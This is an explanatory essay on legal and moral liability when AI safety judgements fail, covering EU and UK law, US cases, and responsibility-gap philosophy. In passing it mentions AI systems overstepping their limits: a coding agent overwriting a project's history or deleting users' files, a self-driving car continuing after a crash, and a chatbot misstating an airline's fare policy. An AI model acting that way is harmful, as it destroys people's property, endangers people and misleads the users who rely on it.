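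The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product. It covers products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. A manufacturer can be liable even if it took reasonable care. The term "manufacturer" includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so keeping its cars instead of selling them would not exempt an operator like Cruise.

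Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning and any recall. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This could apply to a separate tool that exists only to block dangerous commands, but applies less clearly to a car, whose purpose is transport. Even for the tool, one missed danger would be evidence of a defect but not proof. A better later version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so Anthropic's improvements to its classifier would not be enough to show a defect in the original.

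Because the maker controls the evidence, Articles 9 and 10 let an injured person who shows that a claim is plausible ask the court to order its disclosure, within limits that protect trade secrets. For a safety judgement, relevant evidence might include test results at different thresholds and reports of dangers the AI missed earlier. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

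The injured person otherwise has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but further presumptions can help. One applies to an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use, which might cover Cruise's car but probably not software that misses six patients in 3,000 cleared scans, the rate its maker predicted. Another applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person can show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

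Article 11 reflects the maker's power to correct errors after a sale. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect is due to software under its control or to the lack of an update needed for safety. The ability to supply updates counts as control. The maker of an X-ray system that grows less accurate as hospitals change their scanners could therefore be liable for not updating it.

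Makers still have a separate defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. It will seldom excuse a missed danger of a kind the maker has already measured.

Under Article 13, a third party's fault does not reduce what the maker owes the injured person. If a driver fails to correct a defective self-driving system and it hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can still recover full compensation from the maker, which can then try to reclaim a share from the driver under national law. This protects the victim but does not prevent the driver from becoming a moral crumple zone. The injured person's own fault, however, can reduce the award. On the facts of the Cruise crash, the Nissan driver's conduct would not lower the pedestrian's compensation, but her crossing against the signal might.

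Article 15 prevents a maker from using a contract to limit or exclude this liability to the injured person. A clause in an app's terms making the user accept every risk would have no effect on such a claim. Companies can still agree among themselves who ultimately pays.

These protections apply only to the kinds of damage listed in Article 6, and only people can claim, not companies.

| Harm after a wrong safety judgement | Covered if the product was defective? |
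|---|---|
| A car injures a pedestrian | Yes |
| A patient's disease worsens because software cleared the scan | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes a self-employed designer's client files | No, because the data are for professional use |
| An agent wipes a company's customer database | No, for the same reason and because the claimant is a company |

The last two rows describe the harm a coding agent is most likely to cause. The business would have to rely on its contract with the maker or on national negligence law. Article 15 does not apply to those claims, so the maker's standard terms may cap the maker's liability.

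The directive takes effect through national laws, which countries must adopt by 9 December. By August 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven, including France, had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, people injured there will generally have to sue under its existing law. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, while Great Britain has its own regime for self-driving cars.

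The national laws will differ somewhat. Finland's draft leaves out the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany's keeps it. Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents, whereas Finland's would limit such orders to evidence that already exists, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. This difference could decide the case for someone trying to learn how often a system has missed similar dangers.

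### Systems that are safer than people

The main objection to holding makers responsible is that a system may cause harm and still be much safer than the people it replaces. *Fortune* reported in November that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It seems perverse to call such a car defective, and if liability makes it more expensive, more people may travel with less safe drivers.

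A maker whose cars are this much safer can afford a good deal of liability, which partly answers the worry about cost. If Waymo had to pay for all 18 crashes, including those that other drivers caused, it would still pay less than the human drivers would, as long as they were at fault in more than 18 of their 100 crashes and the average payment was the same. However, juries may well award more against a large company.

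An average safety record can also hide a flaw that is easy to fix. At the rate Cruise estimated, its flaw would recur about three to 27 times in 270 million miles. That might hardly change a fleet's overall record, but each recurrence could leave someone badly hurt, and a software update could prevent it. In design-defect cases, courts compare a product with a better version of itself, so being safer than human drivers is not a complete defence. Waymo's record is a good reason to allow its cars on the road, but a court could not use it to decide whether the company should have stopped them from passing school buses.

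The law professor Ryan Abbott proposed a compromise in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). If a maker can show that its system is safer than a reasonable person, a court should judge the system's conduct as it would a person's, and the maker should pay only if that conduct was negligent. Abbott wanted to stop strict liability from discouraging safer machines. The proposal could also help injured people, who would not need experts to find the fault in the code.

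Cruise would probably lose under this standard too. Koopman quotes the investigation's finding that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". A careful programmer also would not read "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. For a missed disease, the outcome would depend on whether a competent radiologist would have seen it on that scan.

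Applying a human standard to machines is a problem because they have different strengths. In Tempe, Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. If she had been visible to a human for only half a second, a court applying the human standard might have excused the car, even though it had detected her in time to stop. Under the reasonable-alternative-design test, the court would still hold the maker to what its sensors made possible.

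## The view that the deploying organisation is responsible

The hospital, rather than the company that sells it software for reading X-rays, decides that its patients will go without a radiologist. The hospital also chooses which patients the system covers, often sets the threshold for escalating a scan, and employs the people who read the escalated scans. On this view, the deployer should answer for a missed danger because its own decisions exposed the patient to that risk.

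The deployer also benefits whenever the system acts without review. When the invented hospital loosened its threshold, it saved its radiologists' time, but the system missed 24 more patients, who had no say in the decision. If the hospital has to pay for the extra misses, it must weigh that cost against what it saves on salaries.

An injured patient knows which hospital treated her but may never learn who made its software. If the hospital pays her first, it can argue with its suppliers afterwards, and she doesn't have to work out which of them was at fault. The public also seems more willing to blame hospitals than software makers. Bevan Brittan's *AI in healthcare* describes research in which 34% of people would hold the individual clinician responsible for a problem that AI missed, 24% the hospital or NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals in England) and 6% the technology company.

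This argument suits large organisations best. A freelance programmer who uses Claude Code is both deployer and reviewer, and has no staffing decisions to make. Waymo is both maker and deployer, so it makes little difference which of the two roles carries the responsibility.

### Three legal routes to the hospital

English lawyers have worked through the hospital example in some detail. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues (July 2026), sets out how existing law applies to harm that nobody intended. It is a legal statement written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a government-backed group of lawyers, judges and academics. The statement does not bind the courts, but Whittaker, who advised the drafters, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the group's earlier statements. The drafters conclude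 that England needs no special liability regime for AI. An AI system is not a legal person, so courts have to place liability on the people and companies around it.

If the invented hospital were in England, one of its six missed patients could sue, arguing that it was negligent in selecting, configuring or monitoring the system. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the drafters would treat failure to check whether a system suits its task as a likely breach of duty. A hospital that loosened its threshold without measuring the risk among the added scans would have a weak defence.

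On this view, a hospital that never checked the scans its software cleared would also be responsible. Its radiologists could reread a random 300 of 3,000 cleared scans. If the software was missing disease in 0.2% of cleared scans, as expected, they would find fewer than one miss on average. If the rate had risen to 1%, they would find about three. An audit of this size would probably reveal a fivefold increase in the miss rate, but not a small one.

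But a hospital can test the software on its own scans, choose the strict threshold, audit the results and still miss six patients. In that case it probably took reasonable care, and a negligence claim would fail. A patient could instead argue that hiring an AI provider was careless in itself, but the legal publisher i-law describes this as a claim of last resort.

Vicarious liability would make the hospital pay if an employed radiologist had carelessly missed the disease. But software cannot commit a legal wrong, so when it clears the scan, the hospital is vicariously liable only if an employee used the system carelessly, for example by entering the wrong threshold.

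The patient's best route is a non-delegable duty, whose holder stays liable no matter who or what carries out the task. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty, and listed five features of such cases. An X-ray patient's case readily fits four of them: she is vulnerable, she is already in the hospital's care, she cannot control how the hospital does its work, and the hospital has handed over part of that work.

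The UKJT applies this duty to an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it took on. A&O Shearman add that the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The UKJT included this analysis only after a public consultation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

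The fifth feature in *Woodland* is harder to apply. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the rule as making the organisation responsible for the negligence of the contractor that did the work. If the maker carelessly released a faulty update, the hospital would be responsible. But six misses in 3,000 cleared scans may involve no carelessness by anyone. A court could then dismiss the claim, or it could hold the hospital liable if a competent radiologist would have seen the disease. The second approach would stop patients from losing protection when a hospital replaces a doctor with software.

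A hospital could also cite *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), in which the Court of Appeal held that a London hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's careless work on a tissue sample. However, the sample came from a woman in Jordan whom the hospital was not treating, so a patient who comes in for an X-ray has a stronger claim.

Whether the hospital is liable therefore depends on both the route and the cause of the miss.

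| Why the system missed the disease | Negligence | Vicarious liability | Non-delegable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital employee carelessly loosened the threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The maker carelessly released a faulty update | Only if the hospital should have noticed | No | Probably |
| Nobody was careless, and the miss rate was as predicted | No | No | Unsettled |

### When several parties were careless

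A court normally asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. When several parties make mistakes, this test can let all of them off. Imagine a system that clears scans with a risk score below 10, and a diseased scan that should score 15. The hospital carelessly raises the threshold to 13. The maker's faulty update lowers the score by three points, and a contractor's poor maintenance of the scanner lowers it by another three. The scan scores 9, and the system clears it, as it would have done if any one of the three mistakes had not been made.

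The system would still have cleared the scan if only one of these mistakes had been avoided, so each party can argue that its own mistake made no difference. No mistake would have caused the miss on its own either. But if none of the mistakes had been made, a radiologist would have seen the scan.

English courts can deal with some cases like this by asking whether each party's carelessness made a "material contribution" to the damage, as they already do in claims about industrial disease and clinical negligence. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the drafters as seeing "no reason in principle" why the approach could not extend to AI. The approach works only against careless parties, so it does not help a patient who was missed even though the hospital and the maker were both careful.

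A claim can also fail because records are missing. If the hospital should have kept the scan's risk score but did not, the patient may be unable to show why the system cleared the scan. Mandagere notes that a court can respond by judging her evidence generously and the hospital's critically.

### Liability for not using AI

Professionals may also be negligent for failing to use AI. The UKJT gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is effective at finding tumours. Clyde & Co expect courts to apply the usual test for doctors, which is whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision and whether that opinion withstands logical analysis. Because the example concerns a tool that helps a radiologist find disease, it does not imply that a hospital must let software clear scans alone.

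The drafters also warn that a professional who does not oversee an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent, according to Legal Futures, a legal news site. A hospital could safely let the system act alone if a well-chosen threshold and regular audits count as oversight, but not if oversight means reading every scan. The looser reading fits better with the drafters' view that reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation, but a hospital can't be sure that a court would adopt that reading.

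### Treating software like an employee

Some American scholars would have the law treat faulty software more like a careless employee. Anat Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), proposes treating an AI system as an agent, so that the party using it pays for the harm it causes, much as an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a person with an AI.

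This principle is attractive in the hospital example because the patient needs the same diagnosis whether a radiologist or software reads her scan, and the hospital alone decided to use software. But employers are liable only for their employees' wrongful mistakes, and even a competent radiologist misses some disease. A court would still need a standard for judging the software's mistakes, and could use the human standard that Abbott proposed for makers.

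US agency law does not yet go this far. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of that law, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot be an agent.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

At least one deployer has already tried to blame its software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the airline issuing the ticket. The airline did not allow claims after travel, a rule it had published on another page of its website. When Moffatt sought the money, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

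In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. California now bars a similar defence by statute.

The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement, not an action that injured someone. It also rested on negligence, so it does not show that a careful deployer would be liable. Legal Futures reports that no English court has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement on a company's behalf. The UKJT's drafters expect that a company will generally be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it.

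### Mobley v. Workday

When a deployer hands a decision to software, the software's maker may also become legally responsible for that decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). US laws against job discrimination cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer, and Mobley argues that Workday is such an agent.

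In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue the claim that the software disadvantaged protected groups. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose software recommended some candidates and rejected others. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be an agent of an employer who used it to filter out everyone over 40. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed older applicants to bring their age claims together. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a judge has since let claims under California law proceed too.

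More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to reject broader classes that could include millions of applicants. It argues that employers make the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

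Workday's defence is, in effect, that the deployer is responsible. Chang replies that responsibility depends on who really makes the decision. If recruiters can reject the software's recommendations but almost never do, Chang would treat the software's maker as an agent. The employer would still be liable under this approach, because the law covers both employers and agents. The same reasoning seems to apply to software that clears X-rays on its own, but Mobley's claim depends on statutes that name agents, which a patient claiming for an injury cannot use.

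### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The amount of oversight needed depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

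Article 14 does not generally require a human to approve each output. A hospital could therefore let software clear scans without human review and still comply. But a radiologist can't override a result she never sees, so oversight would have to come from audits, alerts and the power to change the threshold or switch the system off.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, they must tell the maker and the authorities and suspend its use. Article 25 covers companies that change a high-risk system's intended purpose, so a hospital might also take on the maker's duties if it used a tool made for finding disease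 to clear healthy patients, as the Dutch researchers did in their study.

These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A company that breaches Article 26 will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not give an injured patient a right to compensation, and the EU has dropped a separate proposal on AI liability. A patient could still use a breach as evidence that the hospital was negligent under national law.

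### What deployers cannot see or recover

The main objection to this view is that deployers often can't inspect the safety judgement they rely on. A hospital may see a scan's risk score without knowing how the software produced it, and an update can change the software's behaviour overnight.

Deployers can have some control over a system without seeing inside it. Chang points out that employers using Workday can audit its results, override its decisions, disable features or end the contract. A hospital has similar powers over an AI that reads scans. It can check the system's work, as it would a radiologist's, and refuse to buy a system whose maker won't disclose the miss rate at each threshold. These powers justify holding the hospital responsible for careless selection and monitoring. They are a weaker reason to make a deployer bear the full cost of a hidden flaw, especially if the deployer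 is a small clinic with too few scans to notice one.

Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, an English hospital that compensates a patient can recover a fair share of the cost from the developer, but only if the developer would also have been liable to the patient. A&O Shearman report that the developer of a specialised tool may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. If the developer was careful, the hospital may recover nothing, because strict product liability in Britain generally does not cover software sold on its own.

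The contract between the hospital and the maker can further reduce what the hospital recovers. Suppose a patient wins £900,000 and a court finds the maker two-thirds responsible, but the contract caps the maker's liability at £100,000. The hospital recovers £100,000 instead of £600,000 and bears the other £800,000. *AI in UK Healthcare*, from the NHS support organisation Midlands and Lancashire CSU, warns that procurement contracts often do not state who is liable for harm, which leaves the risk with the hospital.

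A cap on recovery doesn't justify leaving the patient unpaid, since the hospital, not the patient, agreed to the contract. But the cap weakens the argument from incentives, because a maker that will never pay more than £100,000 has less reason to fix a flaw that costs its customers millions. Large hospital groups can demand a higher cap or a lower price, while a small clinic usually has to accept the maker's standard terms.

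The UKJT sees limits to the deployer's liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that "a developer and/or deployer" would very probably be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The UKJT also accepts that, without fault or a rule of strict liability, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The patient will therefore bear the loss from a miss that involves no carelessness, unless the courts extend the hospital's non-delegable duty to cover it.

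## The view that no one is fully to blame

Suppose the invented hospital takes every reasonable precaution, and its software, set to the strict threshold, still misses six patients with serious disease. Some philosophers would say that nobody deserves blame for the harm to those six, and that such harms will become more common as machines make more decisions.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. An operating manual gives users control over a machine by telling them what it will do. If a candle burns a house down, we blame whoever lit it, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Sometimes neither the user nor the manufacturer has control. If a Mars rover falls into a hole while a technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm with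 a 20-minute signal delay, we blame nobody, and society bears the loss.

Matthias argues that learning machines will make such blameless losses much more common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The maker of a learning machine lacks that knowledge and control. The machine changes its own rules with experience, and a neural network stores those rules as a mass of numbers that nobody can read.
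3. Often the user cannot supervise the machine either, because it has more information than they do, works too fast or operates where no expert is available.
4. So it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of the harm the machine causes.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

One of his examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The lift's maker may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually be as short as possible on average, but could not have predicted this failure.

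The second premise suits a lift that keeps learning while people use it, but is less convincing for software that the maker trains, freezes and tests before release, as makers usually do with software that reads X-rays. Perhaps nobody can explain why the software gives one scan a score of 8 and another 15, but the maker can run it on 10,000 old scans and count the misses. Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and says that a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not rule out errors, and is therefore "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

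### Weapons and the desire to punish

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. The programmers could not fully predict what it would do, and the commander's orders did not fully determine it. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow warns that commanders could end up "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for decisions to kill, so he objects to using these weapons at all.

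That conclusion does not easily apply to hospitals. People in medicine already accept that some patients will die even when everyone treating them is careful, and a hospital that misses a tumour did not set out to harm anyone.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher focuses on people's desire to punish someone after a harm. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they try to match the punishment to how blameworthy the wrongdoer is. Danaher expects robots to cause more harm for which nobody deserves this kind of punishment, since he thinks it requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. Large teams also divide any blame among many people, leaving little for each. He calls it a retribution gap when people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

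Danaher thinks the law can compensate victims fairly easily, through strict liability or insurance, but cannot so easily satisfy their desire to punish. He worries that people will look for scapegoats and lose respect for a legal system that finds nobody to punish. Elish's moral crumple zone is one form this scapegoating could take.

### Replies to the argument

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm (2017) replies that today's machines do not act independently of people. He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult planned the robbery and is supervising it. Similarly, a self-driving car pursues goals that people gave it, and those people can stop it or change its software. Nyholm adds that unpredictability alone is no excuse, because someone who chooses to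 use a dangerous device that behaves randomly is responsible for the harm it does.

The robbery is an imperfect comparison, because the adult wants the robbery to happen, while no hospital wants its software to miss a tumour. Another of Nyholm's examples is closer. A parent asks a small child to rake leaves and keeps watch. If the child hurt a passer-by with the rake, we would want to know whether the parent had been careless. The parent is the right person to question because they were in charge, but they might have taken every sensible precaution.

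Nyholm leaves open which human is most responsible when several share control, but he suggests asking who can stop the machine, who is best placed to monitor it, who broadly understands how it works and whose preferences it follows. In a system with an escalation threshold, the answer to the last question is whoever set the threshold, because the system follows that person's view of how much risk is acceptable.

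Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denying that the technology creates a gap at all. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning. If we can trace responsibility for a harm to a human, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, then nobody deserves blame, so there is still no gap.

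Tigard is right that a lack of blame is not a problem in itself. If everyone involved acted well, no guilty person has escaped. But a patient whose cancer went unnoticed may still need money, an explanation and some assurance that the hospital will do better. According to *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024), Tigard accepts something like this. He points out that we already hold people accountable for what their dogs do, although dogs are unpredictable and cannot answer for themselves. He would likewise demand improvement after an AI causes harm.

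Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) usefully separate these demands in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that complicated organisations can produce all four even without learning machines.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The system misses six patients at a well-chosen threshold |
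| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software cleared her scan |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its conduct to citizens | The hospital cannot justify a threshold that its supplier chose |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and carry out their duty to prevent harm | The engineers and the managers each assume that the other group is counting misses |

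A hospital can prevent the last three even if nobody is to blame for the six misses. It can keep records, publish its reasons for choosing the threshold and assign a named person to count misses. More explainable software would help the doctor, but it would not ensure that anyone counts the misses.

### What the person who sets a threshold accepts

Matthias discusses a system much like the hospital's. It looks for lung cancer in microscope images of cells, and its designers made it assume cancer when in doubt, so that it would rarely miss a case but raise more false alarms. He argues that the programmer has done the best he could and is not to blame for the remaining errors if everyone knows the machine's limits beforehand. In his view, society as a whole has decided to accept the risk.

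But a particular company or hospital chose the threshold, not society, and it could have chosen another. Vallor and Vierkant say the most obvious reply to Matthias is that people who deploy a "predictably unpredictable" system are responsible for the harm. The invented hospital can foresee the harm, because it knows that its software will miss about six patients, although it cannot know which six. It also has control, because it can move the threshold. Matthias's footnote is unconvincing here because a hospital can know that it is putting patients at risk without knowing who they are.

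Even if the hospital foresaw the risk and could control it, it deserves blame only if the risk it accepted was unreasonable. Engineers who design a busy road know that people will probably die on it, but we do not blame them for each death if the road is reasonably safe.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a standard proposed by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Simpson and Müller think society can accept that AI, like bridges, will sometimes fail without anyone being at fault, provided the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. The last condition cannot determine when an AI should refer a scan to a radiologist, because a stricter threshold is always feasible. Someone has to make a judgment, beyond engineering, about how many misses to accept in order to save radiologists' time.

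Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to leaving such decisions to experts, who may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect while the public reasonably disagrees. They note that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to decide whether a doctor was negligent. A hospital that consulted patients before setting its threshold would have a better answer to this objection than one that accepted the maker's default.

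Suppose the invented hospital loosened its threshold to save money and had no good justification for the 24 extra misses. If it kept the risk scores, it could tell those 24 patients apart from the other six, because their scores would fall between the old threshold and the new one. The managers who approved the change would be to blame for the harm to the 24, even though they could not have named any of them in advance. The system would have missed the other six under the old threshold too, so if that threshold was reasonable, nobody is to blame for those misses.

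The managers' conduct could even meet Danaher's demanding standard for punishment, since recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. He expects that makers will seldom be reckless because their machines will behave in ways they did not anticipate, but that is hard to say of a company that has measured its product's miss rate. A hospital should not escape blame by never measuring the rate, since it could easily have found out. Blaming an individual engineer is harder. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would blame a manager who knowingly put an unpredictable car on the road, but they are less sure about developers, who have less say in such decisions.

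The case for a responsibility gap is stronger when a system fails in a way nobody has seen before, but it soon weakens as that kind of failure becomes familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than he expected. It was debatable at the time whether he had been negligent, but few people would accept his excuse now that worms are familiar.

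### Moral luck

Two drivers each look at their phones for two seconds. One hits and kills a child who steps in front of the car, and the other gets home safely. Most people blame the first driver far more, although the only difference between them was outside their control. Philosophers call this moral luck. If blame should depend only on what people control, the two drivers are equally to blame.

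Escalation thresholds raise the same problem, but the role of luck depends on the number of cases. If the invented hospital expects six misses, its chance of having none is about one in 400. It can hardly call its misses bad luck, because chance mainly determines which patients are missed. A small clinic that clears 30 scans at the same risk has about a 94% chance of missing no one. If it does miss a patient, it has acted no worse than many clinics that took the same risk and missed no one.

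It would therefore be unfair to blame the unlucky clinic more than others that made the same choice. If the threshold was unreasonable, all of them acted wrongly, including those that harmed nobody. Compensation cannot work this way, because only the patient whose disease went unnoticed needs it. Nyholm describes how Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin would deal with this problem for self-driving cars. They would make all users share the cost of crashes through compulsory insurance or a tax, because everyone who uses such a car creates a similar risk.

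### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that loses control of its AI from using the responsibility gap as a legal defence. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a person can no longer defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The section expressly allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations. Suppose a coding agent wrongly classifies a command as safe and deletes a customer's files. The maker cannot argue that the agent made its own decision, but it can argue that a disk failure had already destroyed the files, that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that the customer was partly at fault for writing an exception that let the command through.

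The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which the autonomy defence had succeeded. It cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as a failed attempt. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as also excluding evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The version the committee analysed did not mention such evidence, but the final law protects it. One supporter acknowledged that the bill would not make an injured person's case easier to prove.

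The law therefore closes only part of the gap. Matthias's argument rests on a lack of foresight and control, and a company can still claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. That claim will be weak if the company has measured how often its system makes the same kind of mistake, and stronger if the failure was new.

### Making the AI a legal person

Another proposal would make the AI itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Companies are already legal persons, though they have no minds. If an X-ray system had its own fund, an injured patient could claim against the fund without working out whether the hospital or the maker was at fault.

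But a person or company would have to provide the money. If the maker gave the system £1 million and the system caused £5 million of harm, the patients would lose £4 million while the maker kept its profits. The California committee quotes a warning by the legal scholar Michael Duffy that those who profit from AI might escape liability in this way. Requiring the hospital or the maker to buy insurance would give patients a fund to claim from without making the software a legal person.

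Giving AI legal personality would do little to satisfy people who want someone punished. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were unsatisfied with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers to suffer. He also warns that a manufacturer could make its robots more humanlike so that people would blame the robots instead of the company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that legal personality for AI could distract people from their own duty to prevent harm. The European Commission did not take up the idea of granting it.

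### Paying the victim first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 separates compensation from blame. If an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone injured, including an insured person in the car. Injured people do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The Act covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves safely.

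Suppose such a car wrongly judges a junction to be clear and injures a cyclist, who loses £500,000 as a result. The insurer compensates her and can then try to recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to her, such as the maker if the car was defective. If nobody else is liable, the insurer bears the loss and spreads it across its customers' premiums. A patient harmed by a miss that was nobody's fault in an English hospital has no such protection and may receive nothing.

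Fault still matters under the Act. If the cyclist was partly to blame, her compensation may fall. A person in charge of the car receives nothing from the insurer if the accident happened entirely because they carelessly let the car start driving itself when that was inappropriate. Insurers can also limit what they pay to a policyholder who knowingly failed to install an essential safety update.

A no-fault fund could do something similar where there is no motor insurer. Under a program Congress created in 1986, Americans can claim compensation for injuries from routine vaccines without showing that the manufacturer was at fault. They must still show that the vaccine caused the injury, although the program presumes this for certain injuries that appear within a set time. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. A fund for X-ray software could charge hospitals for each scan the software cleared,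 but it would have to separate the harm caused by a late diagnosis from the harm the disease would have done anyway.

Private insurance for AI is developing unevenly. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Some companies sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched one with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy could help the invented hospital if its software began to miss 30 patients instead of six. It would probably not cover the six misses the hospital expected from the start.

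### Compensation without blame

If an insurer or a fund pays for every missed danger, the people who set thresholds may become less careful. Suppose a fund pays an average of £5,000 for each missed patient and charges every hospital £10 for each scan its software clears. At the strict threshold, the invented hospital pays £30,000 and its six misses cost the fund £30,000. At the looser threshold, it pays £50,000 but its 30 misses cost the fund £150,000, and other hospitals have to cover the difference.

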